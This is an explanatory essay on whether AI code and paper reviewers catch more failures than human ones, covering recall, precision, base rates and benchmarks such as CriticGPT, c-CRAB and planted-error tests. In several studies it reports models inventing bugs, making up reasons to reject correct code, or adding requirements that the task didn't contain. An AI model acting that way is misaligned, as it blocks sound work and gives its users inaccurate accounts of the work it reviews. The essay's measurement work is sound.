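# Leading indicators that AI reviewers catch more failures than human reviewers

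## What it means for an AI reviewer to beat a human one

Programmers read each other's code before it goes into a product, scientists referee each other's manuscripts, and moderators check posts against a site's rules. AI systems now do much of this checking, so anyone who runs a software team or a journal has to decide how far to rely on them. That decision depends on whether the AI reviews better than people do, and "better" is hard to define. A small bug in a widely used program illustrates most of the difficulties.

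Curl is a tool and code library for moving data over networks. In mid-2025 a contributor opened a pull request (a code change submitted for review before it is merged) that let other programs tell curl the network had changed. It added two switches. According to curl's documentation, one clears the cache of addresses curl has looked up, and the other stops curl from reusing old connections. The change gave both switches the same numerical value, so a program that asked for either one always got both. Doroshev recounts in *This Week in Changelogs* that three people took part in the review and two approved the change. The bug went out in versions 8.16.0 to 8.19.0 and was later found by Codex Security, an AI tool from OpenAI that scans code for flaws.

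The three people and Codex Security are all *reviewers*, people or AI systems that check finished or proposed work for failures, before or after anyone accepts it. A *failure* is a defect that the review should catch, such as a bug, a security flaw, a false claim in a paper, a rule-breaking post or a harmful action by an AI agent. This one became an *escaped failure* because it passed review and was found later. *Recall* is the share of the real failures present that a reviewer flags. *Precision* is the share of the reviewer's flags that mark real failures, and a *false alarm* is a flag on work that has no failure. Measuring recall and precision requires an *answer key*, a list of the real failures in the work.

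For the curl change, the key has one known entry. The people scored zero out of one and Codex Security scored one out of one, which is close to worthless as a comparison. Nobody knows what else might be wrong with that change. And the story exists only because the AI tool found the bug. When a person spots a mistake in review and the author fixes it, no AI tool ever gets the chance to miss it, and nobody writes it up. (Doroshev also has a story with the roles reversed. Claude, Anthropic's model, co-wrote a change to curl that assumed one byte order on a family of processors that can run in either. The maintainers merged it, and a few days later a person noticed.)

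Whether a finding is a false alarm depends on what counts as a failure. In 2026 Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, received a scan of curl by Anthropic's Mythos model that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl security team accepted one, rejected three as false positives and classed the last as an ordinary bug. So the scan's precision was 20%, or 40% if ordinary bugs count as failures.

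The event to watch for is the *crossover*, when AI reviewers catch more failures than a stated *human baseline* at a comparable false-alarm rate and cost. The human baseline means particular people, with their skill, time and tools. Headlines tend to omit both the baseline and the false-alarm rate and cost, but the comparison depends on them.

### Why catching more is not enough

Take 1,000 proposed changes, of which 20 contain a serious defect and 980 are sound. Two reviewers go through all of them.

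| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 80% | 60% |
| Share of sound changes flagged | 10% | 1% |
| Defects caught, out of 20 | 16 | 12 |
| False alarms, out of 980 | 98 | about 10 |
| Precision | 14% | 55% |

Reviewer A catches more bad changes, but six out of every seven changes it flags are sound. Sound changes outnumber bad ones 49 to 1, so even a modest error rate on the sound ones produces far more false alarms than real catches.

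Whether A or B is the better reviewer depends on how we weigh missed defects against false alarms. A finds four more defects than B but raises about 88 more false alarms, or 22 for each extra defect. If an engineer takes 15 minutes to dismiss a false alarm, each extra defect takes five and a half hours. That time is well spent if the defect would let strangers into a payment system, but not if it would only misalign a button. The calculation also assumes that people keep reading A's flags carefully, which they may not. The essay *What Is Code Review For?* lists this problem, usually called *alert fatigue*, among the reasons reviewers fail, because people who see too many false positives can no longer judge the reports reliably. If A's readers wrongly dismiss a quarter of the real defects it finds, A's total falls to 12, the same as B's, and they still have 98 false alarms to deal with.

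Precision depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common defects are. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 changes were bad instead of 20. Reviewer A's precision would rise from 14% to 67% with no gain in skill, and each extra defect caught would bring fewer than two false alarms. Test sets often contain far more failures than real work does, so they can overstate the precision a reviewer would have in practice. For example, Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, trained a classifier to pick out changes to the Linux kernel that introduce bugs. It reached 92.2% recall, flagged 1.2% of safe changes and had 98.7% precision. Those three numbers are consistent only if about half of the test changes were bad. At the 2% base rate in the table, the same classifier would have a precision of about 61%, which is still good but means that about four in ten flags would be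 false.

Published results often give only half of what the table needs, covering either recall or precision. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI systems on 100 errors planted in psychology papers. The best system caught 71, but the test did not measure false positives. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's engineers marked less than 1% of its AI reviewer's findings as incorrect. This is evidence about precision but not recall.

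### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that AI review has overtaken human review might mean any of these:

- AI beats the typical reviewer working under normal time pressure.
- AI beats the best experts when they have ample time.
- AI alone does as well as AI plus a human.

If AI beats the typical hurried reviewer, a team has good reason to run it on every change, and perhaps to let it replace the quick approval that routine changes get. But replacing a specialist who spends two days reviewing a change to the login system would require evidence that AI beats experts given that much time.

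Removing human reviewers altogether requires evidence that AI alone does as well as AI plus human, which doesn't follow from either of the other claims. Suppose an AI catches 80 failures out of 100 and an expert catches 60. If the AI missed ten of the expert's 60, dropping the expert lets ten more failures through. The decision therefore depends on the number of joint misses (failures that both overlook), not on the two averages. The comparison can also understate what people could add. If the human only approves whatever the AI decides, AI alone will match AI plus human, even if a careful reviewer would have caught many more failures.

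In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. An AI reviewer running on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a composite of correctness, significance and evidence, against 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. That human was the best of at most three journal referees, who were given no extra time for the comparison, so the result doesn't show that the AI beats the best experts. The score also covers only the criticisms a reviewer made, which makes it closer to precision than to recall, the share of a paper's failures that the reviewer caught. Kim and colleagues call current AI reviewers complements to human ones, not substitutes.

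*The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further and argues that coding agents supersede human inspection. It relies partly on earlier research into how little human review finds. Bacchelli and Bird found that reviewers' comments are mostly style corrections, minor improvements and questions about intent, and Czerwonka and colleagues concluded that reviews at Microsoft "do not find bugs", at least not deep errors of logic. This is decent evidence about the typical reviewer but much weaker support for removing people, since a person who finds few bugs may still find the ones the AI misses. The same researchers also credit review with spreading knowledge of the code through a team, a benefit that bug counts don't measure.

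Stenberg's experience at curl suggests keeping both human and AI reviewers. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg calls human reviews "much better" than those of AI bots and says they catch other things. But the bots often still find an issue or two worth fixing in complicated changes after the humans can find nothing more. Few people have seen as many AI reviews as Stenberg, but this is one maintainer's judgement about one unusually careful project.

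### How much human reviewers miss, and why the figure moves

Human reviewers miss most of the errors that researchers insert into test papers. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, three papers with nine major errors inserted in each. On the first paper, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors, or 29%. Training made little difference. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, estimates that training helps each reviewer find about half an error more, but with low certainty because the estimate comes from a single trial. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of AI research agents, reports that reviewers in controlled trials found a quarter to a third of the inserted errors. There are few such trials. Only two of the 22 randomised trials of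 peer review covered in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* used made-up manuscripts with errors added.

Programmers do somewhat better on ordinary bugs. In *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 people reviewed a code change with two planted bugs, and roughly half found each one. The odds of finding one of the two depended on where its file appeared in the change. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues gave 146 people a change with a security hole, and 80 missed it. The researchers told those 80 that the code contained a vulnerability and invited them to look again, but 60 still could not find it.

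These figures depend on the conditions of the review as well as on human ability. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) shows this most clearly, in an experiment with 150 participants and two planted security flaws. The first was sensitive information written into an error message, and the second was the use of MD5, an algorithm long known to be broken, to protect passwords. Of the 33 people who got no special instructions, one found the first flaw (3%) and seven found the second (21%). Of another 41 people who were told to look for security problems, 46% found the first and 61% found the second. Adding a checklist brought no further gain.

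An AI reviewer with 40% recall on those flaws would have comfortably beaten one group and lost to the other, even though the groups differed by little more than an instruction. An AI whose prompt mentions security has received that instruction, so the fair comparison is with the human group that received it too.

In the Chromium OS project, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) found that longer reviews were more likely to catch a security defect, whereas general reviewing experience made no such difference. Fatigue presumably makes long reviews of long changes less effective. *What Is Code Review For?* puts the limit of human concentration at about 400 lines of code, though this is more a rule of thumb than a measurement. People reviewing their own product might well try harder than the participants in *Less is More*, who earned a five-dollar donation to charity. More than two thirds of the people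 who opened that experiment never finished it.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, says that anyone who publishes a human baseline should state at least how much time the people had and what resources they could use. Its reasoning also applies to review. People who lack time, tools or incentives produce an artificially low baseline, which makes the AI look stronger than it is.

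Human reviewers may be reading code less closely in everyday work than they used to, and if so, an AI reviewer could overtake them without improving. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the pool of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. Approvals without any comment also roughly doubled. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) used a much larger sample, of 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. It reports that human comments per thousand lines of code have dropped by about half since early 2024, even though the share of pull requests without traceable AI use that get a human review has held at around 80%. Reviewers may still be catching as many failures,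 since the code reaching them may have become cleaner and need fewer comments.

### Why the measure that matters most arrives late

Teams, journals and users ultimately care about how many failures get through review, so escaped failures are the natural test of any reviewer. They are also a *lagging indicator*, because a failure can be counted only after somebody finds it.

Bugs can go undetected for years. Qu traced 125,183 bugs in the Linux kernel from the change that introduced each one to the change that fixed it. Half were found within about eight months, but the average was 2.1 years, and 13.5% lasted more than five. Bugs that depend on the exact timing of two processes took 5.1 years on average. Security flaws may go undetected even longer. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues measured the lifetimes of these flaws in 11 open-source projects.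 TU Darmstadt's *Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22* gives the average as four years, with about two for the Chromium browser and about seven for the encryption library OpenSSL.

A team that switched to AI review today would therefore see only part of the result after a year, namely the bugs that are easiest to find. Recent code looks cleaner than it is because some of its bugs haven't been found yet. In Qu's data, bugs introduced in 2010 took 9.9 years to find on average and those from 2022 took 0.8, but a bug from 2022 cannot yet have lasted ten years. Statisticians call this *right-censoring*. Qu prefers to compare the share of bugs found within one year, which rose from 0% for 2010 to 69% for 2022. This comparison is fairer but still somewhat biased, because the 69% is a share of the 2022 bugs found so far, and each one found from now on will lower it.

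Better detection can even increase the count of escaped failures. Stenberg reports that curl was receiving four to five times as many security reports in 2026 as in 2024, nearly all of them made with AI, and that it was on course for a record number of published vulnerabilities. Many of those flaws were already in the code, so a sharp rise in curl's escaped failures for 2026 would mostly reflect a change in how people searched for them.

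*Leading indicators* are measurements that change before escaped failures can reveal that AI reviewers have overtaken human ones. Examples include recall on a test with a known answer key, the share of an AI reviewer's comments that developers act on, and the rate of silent approvals by human reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* reports that silent approvals at one company roughly doubled while reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) grew more slowly than pull requests overall. Reverts alone can't show whether the AI reviewers made up for the lost human attention or whether there are failures that nobody has hit yet.

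### The kinds of study

Researchers who don't want to wait for escaped failures to surface need another source of correct answers, and their choice of source biases the result.

When researchers deliberately plant errors in a piece of work, they know exactly what there is to find, so planted errors give the cleanest figures for recall. But planted errors may not resemble natural ones, and Litvak leaves that question open for the hundred in the psychology papers.

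Past human reviews are plentiful, but using them as an answer key favours human reviewers, because humans wrote the key. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), three AI reviewers each recovered between 1.3% and 3.9% of 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised about instruction files for coding agents. The AI reviewers could not score on that measure by finding problems the humans had missed.

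A *back-test* runs a reviewer on past work whose failures are now known. When those failures are incidents or security bugs that got past human review, the comparison favours the AI, because the human reviewers' recall on them is zero and the AI can only match or beat it.

In expert judging, as in the study by Kim and colleagues, specialists rate each criticism on its merits, without an answer key. The AI therefore gets credit for problems that no human reviewer raised, but the method misses problems that nobody raised. Studies of published papers and of moderation decisions also need someone to determine whether each flag is right by consulting the authors, the data or the written policy.

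Records from teams that already use AI review reflect real deadlines and a real mix of good and bad work, which experiments lack. But they rarely include a complete list of the failures in that work, so analysts use substitutes such as accepted comments and reverts. Reviews of AI agents' actions and of research proposals are harder to score because an agent's action may cause harm only later, and a proposal describes work that nobody has done yet.

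## Tests with errors planted on purpose

Researchers can plant errors in programs, research papers, court filings and the logged actions of AI agents, and the steps are much the same each time:

1. Take work that appears sound, such as a program that passes its tests.
2. Introduce an error, for example by turning a "less than" into a "greater than", and write down what is now wrong.
3. Check that the change really is an error and that a careful reader could detect it.
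4. Give the altered work to a reviewer who doesn't know where the error is, and measure recall.
5. Give the same reviewer untouched work and count the false alarms.

Step 4 takes some judgement, because a comment can quote the right line and complain about the wrong thing. Step 5 is easy to skip, and it is hard to do well with research papers. A published paper may have faults of its own, so it takes an expert to tell whether an objection to an unaltered passage is a false alarm. This step is easier with code, since tests can show roughly whether the unaltered program works.

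### CriticGPT and the contractors

OpenAI ran an early test of this kind that included people. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) introduced CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT had learned from human ratings of its answers, and the researchers expected raters to miss more of its mistakes as it improved.

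To get a set of known bugs, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle ones into ChatGPT's answers and explain each as if they had caught it in code review. The contractors also had access to an AI critic, and OpenAI asked them to confirm that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Although OpenAI didn't enforce this rule strictly, the rule made the bugs harder to find.

The contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code and rated them on whether they caught the planted bug, whether they invented problems and how good they were overall. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that this model scored highly. When CriticGPT reviewed new code, a search procedure generated 28 candidate critiques and picked one, giving an adjustable bonus to critiques that raised more points.

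The human reviewers came from the same pool of contractors. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did, though the paper shows the catch rates only in a chart. Raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs. On bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, they preferred CriticGPT's only 63% of the time.

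McAleese and colleagues give three reasons why the people did poorly, in order of importance: they made fewer comments, they sometimes didn't know the Python libraries involved, and some of the bugs were very hard. The first reason matters most for interpreting the result, because every extra comment is another chance to catch the planted bug. In the study, critiques that made more claims caught more bugs, and models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. Human critiques contained far fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than the models' critiques. The study therefore shows that the models had higher recall but also a higher false-alarm rate, which falls short of the crossover. Contractors who started from a CriticGPT draft caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer.

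CriticGPT had also trained on this kind of planted bug, and it learned to overlook types of error that were rarer among them. This training can't fully explain its advantage over the contractors, because ChatGPT had no such training and still beat them. Two side experiments on naturally occurring errors gave less impressive results. In one, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a first person had rated flawless. When it flagged a problem, people who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. A second person working without a critique marked down only 6% of such answers, but about three in four of CriticGPT's flags still led to no serious markdown. In the other experiment, an early critic gave contractors no significant help in telling right from wrong solutions to hard programming-contest problems.

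McAleese and colleagues say that some people could surely outperform these models. Their human baseline was the experienced contractors OpenAI was using in 2024, who reviewed short, single-file pieces of code.

### Errors planted in research papers

By mid-2026 the tests were much larger, and AI systems planted most of the errors. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) put 3,365 errors into 74 papers from eight fields, including econometrics, genomics and particle physics. A program picked out equations, proofs and paragraphs that could be altered, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the alterations, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed those that looked like typos or weren't errors.

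The test covered three review tools and a model simply prompted to review the whole paper at once. OpenAIReview, which is from the Chicago Human+AI Lab, not OpenAI, works through a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary of definitions and claims. The open-source tool coarse assigns different sections to different AI agents. Reviewer3 is a commercial product. The figures below come from the 24 papers on which the researchers could afford to run the most expensive models.

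| Planted error | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5, single prompt | Reviewer3 | coarse with DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experimental design or analysis | 85.2% | 67.0% | 35.4% | 26.3% |
| False claim | 83.3% | 67.0% | 28.1% | 19.6% |
| Faulty reasoning in a proof | 70.0% | 60.0% | 10.0% | 40.0% |
| Local slip in a formula | 47.3% | 45.8% | 18.8% | 16.0% |
| All | 71.6% | 59.8% | 26.5% | 20.7% |

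The two right-hand columns understate how good Reviewer3 and coarse are. Both tools aim to give an author the five to ten most important comments, which is reasonable for a normal paper but lowers their scores on one with dozens of planted errors. Coarse also ran on a cheaper model.

Oddly, the best system missed more than half of the local slips, such as flipped signs, wrong subscripts and altered numbers, which a reader can often spot within a single equation. Running code may help catch them. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a reviewer built on Anthropic's Claude Code wrote and ran small Python checks to catch 91.1% of the numerical errors planted in astrophysics papers. The two tests used different papers and errors, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from running code.

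Different models also miss different errors. Six models together caught 83.3% of the errors in Nguyen and colleagues' test, nearly 12 percentage points more than the best one alone. In the psychology papers that Litvak altered, pooling every system raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93. In the seven cases that remained, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake, so a reviewer would have to know what should have been there to catch them.

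Nguyen and colleagues did not give their planted-error test to human reviewers. But they did compare which paragraphs the official referees and the three AI tools criticised in 70 other papers, submitted to two machine-learning conferences. On average, about 7 paragraphs per paper drew criticism from both, 9 from only the humans and 15 from only the AI tools, so the overlap was about 23% of all criticised paragraphs. The humans wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as comments on its novelty.

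Nobody checked which of those comments were right, so the overlap doesn't show who reviews better. It does suggest that the planted-error test is biased in favor of AI tools. The planted errors were wrong claims, flawed experiments, broken proofs and bad formulas, and AI tools wrote most of the comments on claims, experiments and formal mathematics. A lack of novelty is hard to plant, so a recall of 71.6% on the technical errors is weak evidence of recall on the problems that referees spend much of their effort on.

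The test also left out step 5. The researchers ran a public version of OpenAIReview, and visitors voted on 690 of the 27,587 comments it showed them, 407 up and 283 down. An AI judge attributed 38.5% of the down-votes to false positives. The votes show that false positives annoy users, but too few people voted to establish how common they are.

### Rejecting sound code and passing bad code

Leaving out false alarms can reverse a test's conclusion. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models a description of a programming task with either a correct or a buggy program, and asked whether the program met the description. The models were fairly old, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the strongest, and they could not run the code.

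GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs in HumanEval, a standard set of small Python tasks, when it only had to answer yes or no. It rejected 58.5% when it also had to explain its answer, and 73.2% when it had to propose a fix as well. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rejection rate rose less, from 26.2% to 36.0%. On a second set of tasks, the longest prompt almost eliminated GPT-4o's 19 acceptances of buggy programs but raised its rejections of correct ones from 184 to 451. Judged by recall alone, the longest prompt would look best, even though it produced at least 14 extra false alarms for each extra bug caught, in a test where half the programs were buggy.

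The models mostly made up their reasons for rejecting correct code. In 48.2% of 4,190 such explanations, they claimed the logic was faulty, often without giving an input that would show the fault. In another 14.1%, they added a requirement that the task didn't contain. Even when the models rightly rejected a buggy program, they often got the cause wrong. On HumanEval, GPT-4o's explanation matched the actual type of bug only 59.1% of the time, so scoring only its verdicts overstates how well it understood the bugs.

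Jin and Chen then tried to reduce false rejections. Whenever a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, they ran both versions against tests and overturned the rejection if the original passed. The average false rejection rate across the five models fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, while acceptances of buggy code rose slightly for most models.

In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a newer test that covers code for designing computer chips, twelve models missed very few bugs but still rejected correct designs 21% to 22% of the time. If reviewers with those rates checked 1,000 designs, of which 20 were faulty, they would catch about 19 of the faulty designs and reject about 216 sound ones. Their precision, the share of rejected designs that were faulty, would be about 8%.

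*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, November 2026) found nearly the opposite pattern. In the study, three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 patches (proposed fixes) to Django, a framework for building websites. AI coding agents had written the patches, so the errors were natural, but the test otherwise follows the steps above. All 90 patches passed the tests of a well-known benchmark, but stricter tests, followed by a recheck of every label, showed that 55 were wrong and 35 were correct.

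Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work the model does before it answers. The table shows the share of the 55 wrong patches that each model accepted.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% |

False alarms were rare by comparison. Opus, the largest of the three models, rejected 2 of the 35 correct patches at every effort level. Haiku at medium effort did worst, rejecting 7. These reviewers could run code, and their instructions were to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. Both conditions, and the use of newer models, probably help explain why they rejected correct code so much less often than Jin and Chen's models did.

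Across the nine settings, the models accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews the feedback named the defect that made the patch wrong. These reviews count as catches if a developer reads the comments, but not if an automatic gate checks only the verdict and lets the patch through. Nguyen and colleagues scored comments, so their recall figures fit the first case and could be far off for the second.

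The models may also have been right to accept some of these patches. The stricter tests derive from Django's official fixes and sometimes check for behaviour that the original bug report didn't request. Shen and colleagues had Opus 5.5 sort the 55 wrong patches by whether the report required the tested behaviour. It classified only 6 as clearly required and 32 as clearly not required. At medium and high effort, Opus accepted one of those 6. That is a tiny sample, and Opus was classifying patches it had also reviewed, but patches that were reasonable to accept could account for a good part of the 45%.

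Remembering the official fix didn't help either. Opus could reproduce many of Django's fixes from the bug report alone, but it accepted 71% of the wrong patches in reviews that drew on a remembered fix, compared with 46% in the rest. Opus may accept patches that resemble the fix it remembers, or the patches in those reviews may have been harder to judge.

### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

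The most direct evidence that planted bugs are easier to catch comes from *RTLReviewBench*, which compared planted and unplanted bugs in the same chip designs. Twelve models did 504 reviews of each kind and missed 9 planted bugs and 28 unplanted ones. The planted bugs were single changes, such as a swapped operator, and the others were mistakes AI models made while trying to write correct code. Code with an unplanted bug looks right all the way through, which may be why the bug is harder to see. On this evidence, planting simple errors makes reviewers look better than they are.

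Planted bugs can look natural. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 programmers tried to tell AI-made bugs from real ones and got 55% right, barely better than guessing. In the CriticGPT study, the planted bugs were harder for people to catch than the natural ones, partly because the natural set consisted of bugs that a person had already caught. The difficulty of a planted bug depends on who planted it and what they were trying to do, so no single correction works for every test.

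*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models could detect citations that had been deliberately corrupted in legal documents. Models caught nearly all the citations that pointed to the wrong case. When the citation pointed to the right case but the wrong passage, recall on the hardest examples from court opinions fell to between 36.5% and 60.6%, depending on the model. A researcher could therefore produce almost any average between those figures and 100% by choosing the mix of easy and hard examples.

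Filtering also changes the mix of errors. For its papers outside machine learning, *FLAWS* (2025) kept only 7% of the errors that GPT-5 inserted and 32% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the choice of filter largely determined which errors reviewers saw. Nguyen and colleagues worry that, in their own test, errors written and screened by AI may be the ones that AI reviewers notice most easily.

Even careful answer keys contain mistakes. One member of Nguyen's team checked 40 of the team's planted errors by hand and judged 33 valid, 2 not errors and 5 ambiguous. In *RTLReviewBench*, most models seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one source until an audit traced the problem to mistakes in the answer key.

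An alternative to planting errors is to collect real bugs. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built 1,000 review tasks from bugs that people had confirmed and fixed in open-source projects. The best AI reviewer identified 71.9% of the bugs in its top five comments. This method avoids artificial errors but introduces a different bias, because the answer key contains only bugs that people eventually found. The same reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had spotted before the code was merged and 64.2% of those found afterwards.

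*To Err Is Human* (2025) used planted errors to measure its AI's recall, which was 60.0%. To measure precision, which false alarms lower, it had people check the AI's flags on real papers.

### The missing human scores

The 71.6% from Nguyen and colleagues and the 29% from the *BMJ*'s reviewers in 2008 don't settle whether AI reviewers catch more errors than human reviewers, because the tests were too different. The *BMJ* reviewers were looking for nine major errors in medical trials, while the AI was looking for dozens of mostly technical errors in papers from other fields. As the legal citations show, changing only the errors can move recall by more than the 43 points between those two figures.

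A comparison needs people and AI to review the same altered work, and few studies since CriticGPT have arranged that. Nguyen and colleagues gave their planted errors only to AI systems, as did Shen and colleagues. Older results are for older models. *The role of large language models in the peer-review process* cites a test in which GPT-4 found 7 of 13 errors planted in research papers, about as well as human reviewers. Medicine is a partial exception. *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* compared its two best models with human readers, but the models it tested were also older, from the GPT-4o generation.

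We presumably lack human scores for comparison because human review is expensive. An AI review of a Django patch cost Shen and colleagues between a fifth of a cent and 12 cents, while CriticGPT's contractors needed 50 minutes for a short piece of code. The human scores could still be surprising. In a controlled study that Yang and colleagues describe, expert developers who were given AI-written reviews found more minor problems than developers without them, but no more of the serious ones, and they saved no time.

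Part of this gap would be fairly easy to fill, because Litvak has published the altered psychology papers, the list of errors and everything the AI systems wrote about them. Psychologists could referee the same ten papers, mixed with some unaltered ones. Their recall and false alarms could then be compared directly with those of any model that reviewed the same set.

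## Tests that use past human reviews as the answer key

Many tests use comments from past human reviews as the answer key, because paying people to review altered programs or papers is expensive. People have already reviewed many real ones, and open-source projects publish the comments. Researchers collect finished reviews, discard remarks that identify no problem ("thanks", "looks good"), give the same work to an AI reviewer and measure what share of the human concerns it also raises.

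The errors are real, but the answer key contains only what the human reviewers noticed and wrote down. Researchers also have to decide when an AI comment matches a human one. Recall in these tests ranges from 1% to 85%, partly because researchers define a match so differently.

### Turning comments into tests

Two people can describe the same bug in entirely different words, so comparing the wording of comments works badly. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, compare their effects on the code instead. They built their benchmark, c-CRAB, from 1,313 human comments on 671 pull requests:

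1. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 picked out the 595 comments that named a specific, checkable problem.
2. GPT-5.2 then tried to write a small test for each one. The test had to fail on the code the reviewer saw and pass on the code after the author had dealt with the comment. This worked for 481 comments.
3. A coding agent read each human comment, but not the test, and tried to fix the code. The researchers kept the 234 comments, on 184 pull requests, that led to a passing fix.

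The same coding agent revises the original code using the AI reviewer's comments. If a test now passes, the AI reviewer gets credit for raising the human reviewer's concern behind that test.

| Reviewer | Comments per pull request | Tests passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 32.1% |
| Devin Review | 7.3 | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 23.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 20.1% |
| All four combined | 19.2 | 41.5% |
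| Human reviewers | 1.3 | 100% |

Step 3 discarded every human comment that didn't lead to a passing fix, so the 100% in the last row was guaranteed rather than measured.

The tests can also deny credit to a reviewer that catches a problem but suggests a different fix. Of the 234 tests, 192 check the text or structure of the code rather than its behavior, and some of these accept only the human reviewer's solution. In one pull request, a new database field limited each entry to 200 characters, and the human reviewer asked for an unlimited type. Claude Code noticed the same limit but suggested raising it to 400 or documenting it. It got no credit because the test required the unlimited type. Zhang and colleagues defend this by arguing that a higher limit doesn't solve the underlying problem. That is reasonable for a test of advice, but it leaves a failure that Claude Code caught out of the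 count.

Claude Code, Codex and PR-Agent each passed 38.1% of the 42 tests that run the code. Codex passed only 16.1% of the other tests. Much of the difference between these tools therefore seems to concern how the code should be written rather than whether it works.

The tools did best on concerns about correct behaviour and unusual inputs, and worst on documentation and design. On maintainability, which includes readability and consistency with the rest of the project, they passed between 7.9% and 27.0% of the tests. For instance, one human reviewer wanted the code to detect Google Colab the same way the project already did elsewhere. A maintainer would notice this immediately, but an AI reading the change may have no reason to consider it.

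### Concerns about instruction files

The recall of 1.3% to 3.9% in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* is for reviews of the instruction files that projects now keep for coding agents, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. These files tell agents which commands to run and which conventions to follow. They are written in ordinary prose, so no compiler or test suite can show that a rule in them is wrong.

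Two coders checked 1,987 substantive human comments on these files and dropped 25 as mistaken. The researchers then ran Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode (an open-source coding agent, using a DeepSeek model) on 446 pull requests that they could reconstruct. These pull requests contained 1,912 of the concerns raised in those comments. Each AI reviewer could access the full repository but not the web.

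To count a match, a human judge had to quote an unbroken passage from the AI's review that raised the same concern in the same direction. Praise or a neutral description of something the human reviewer had criticised didn't count. The AI could use different words and propose a different fix, which makes the rule looser than c-CRAB's in that respect. OpenCode recovered 75 concerns, Claude Code 62 and Codex 25. A second, stricter round of judging gave nearly the same scores, though a looser one might have raised them.

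The best of the three did poorly on every kind of concern:

| What the human reviewer objected to | Concerns in the key | Most recovered by one AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Something the agent needs is missing | 648 | 27 |
| A stated fact is wrong | 199 | 10 |
| The content is too trivial to include | 146 | 1 |
| A command, path or link won't work | 134 | 9 |
| The rule shouldn't exist at all | 98 | 5 |
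| The content is out of date | 69 | 5 |
| The file mentions something that never existed | 38 | 0 |

Combining the three reviewers brought the total to only 132 concerns, or 6.9%. And the missed concerns weren't idle ones. Where the outcome was known, authors acted on 71% of the concerns that all three missed, compared with 55% of those that an AI caught. (Both figures are somewhat inflated, because the coders treated an author's action as evidence that a concern was valid.)

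The scores are low partly because the AI reviewers made little effort. Almost a third of Codex's reviews were under 600 characters and dismissed the change without engaging with the instructions. Each product also ran its standard review command, which is presumably better at finding bugs in code than gaps in prose. The people in *Less is More* found far more security flaws when told to look for them, and an AI reviewer told to look for missing or needless rules might also improve a lot.

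Many of the concerns also depend on what a project's maintainers want. For example, a reviewer at Quarkus, a Java framework, asked whether the project was sure it wanted AI agents to use a particular feature. A competent programmer from outside the project might not raise that either. To provide a human baseline, a second group of people could review the same 446 changes to see how many of the first group's concerns they also raise. If they raised 10%, then 3.9% would look much less damning than it does next to an assumed 100%.

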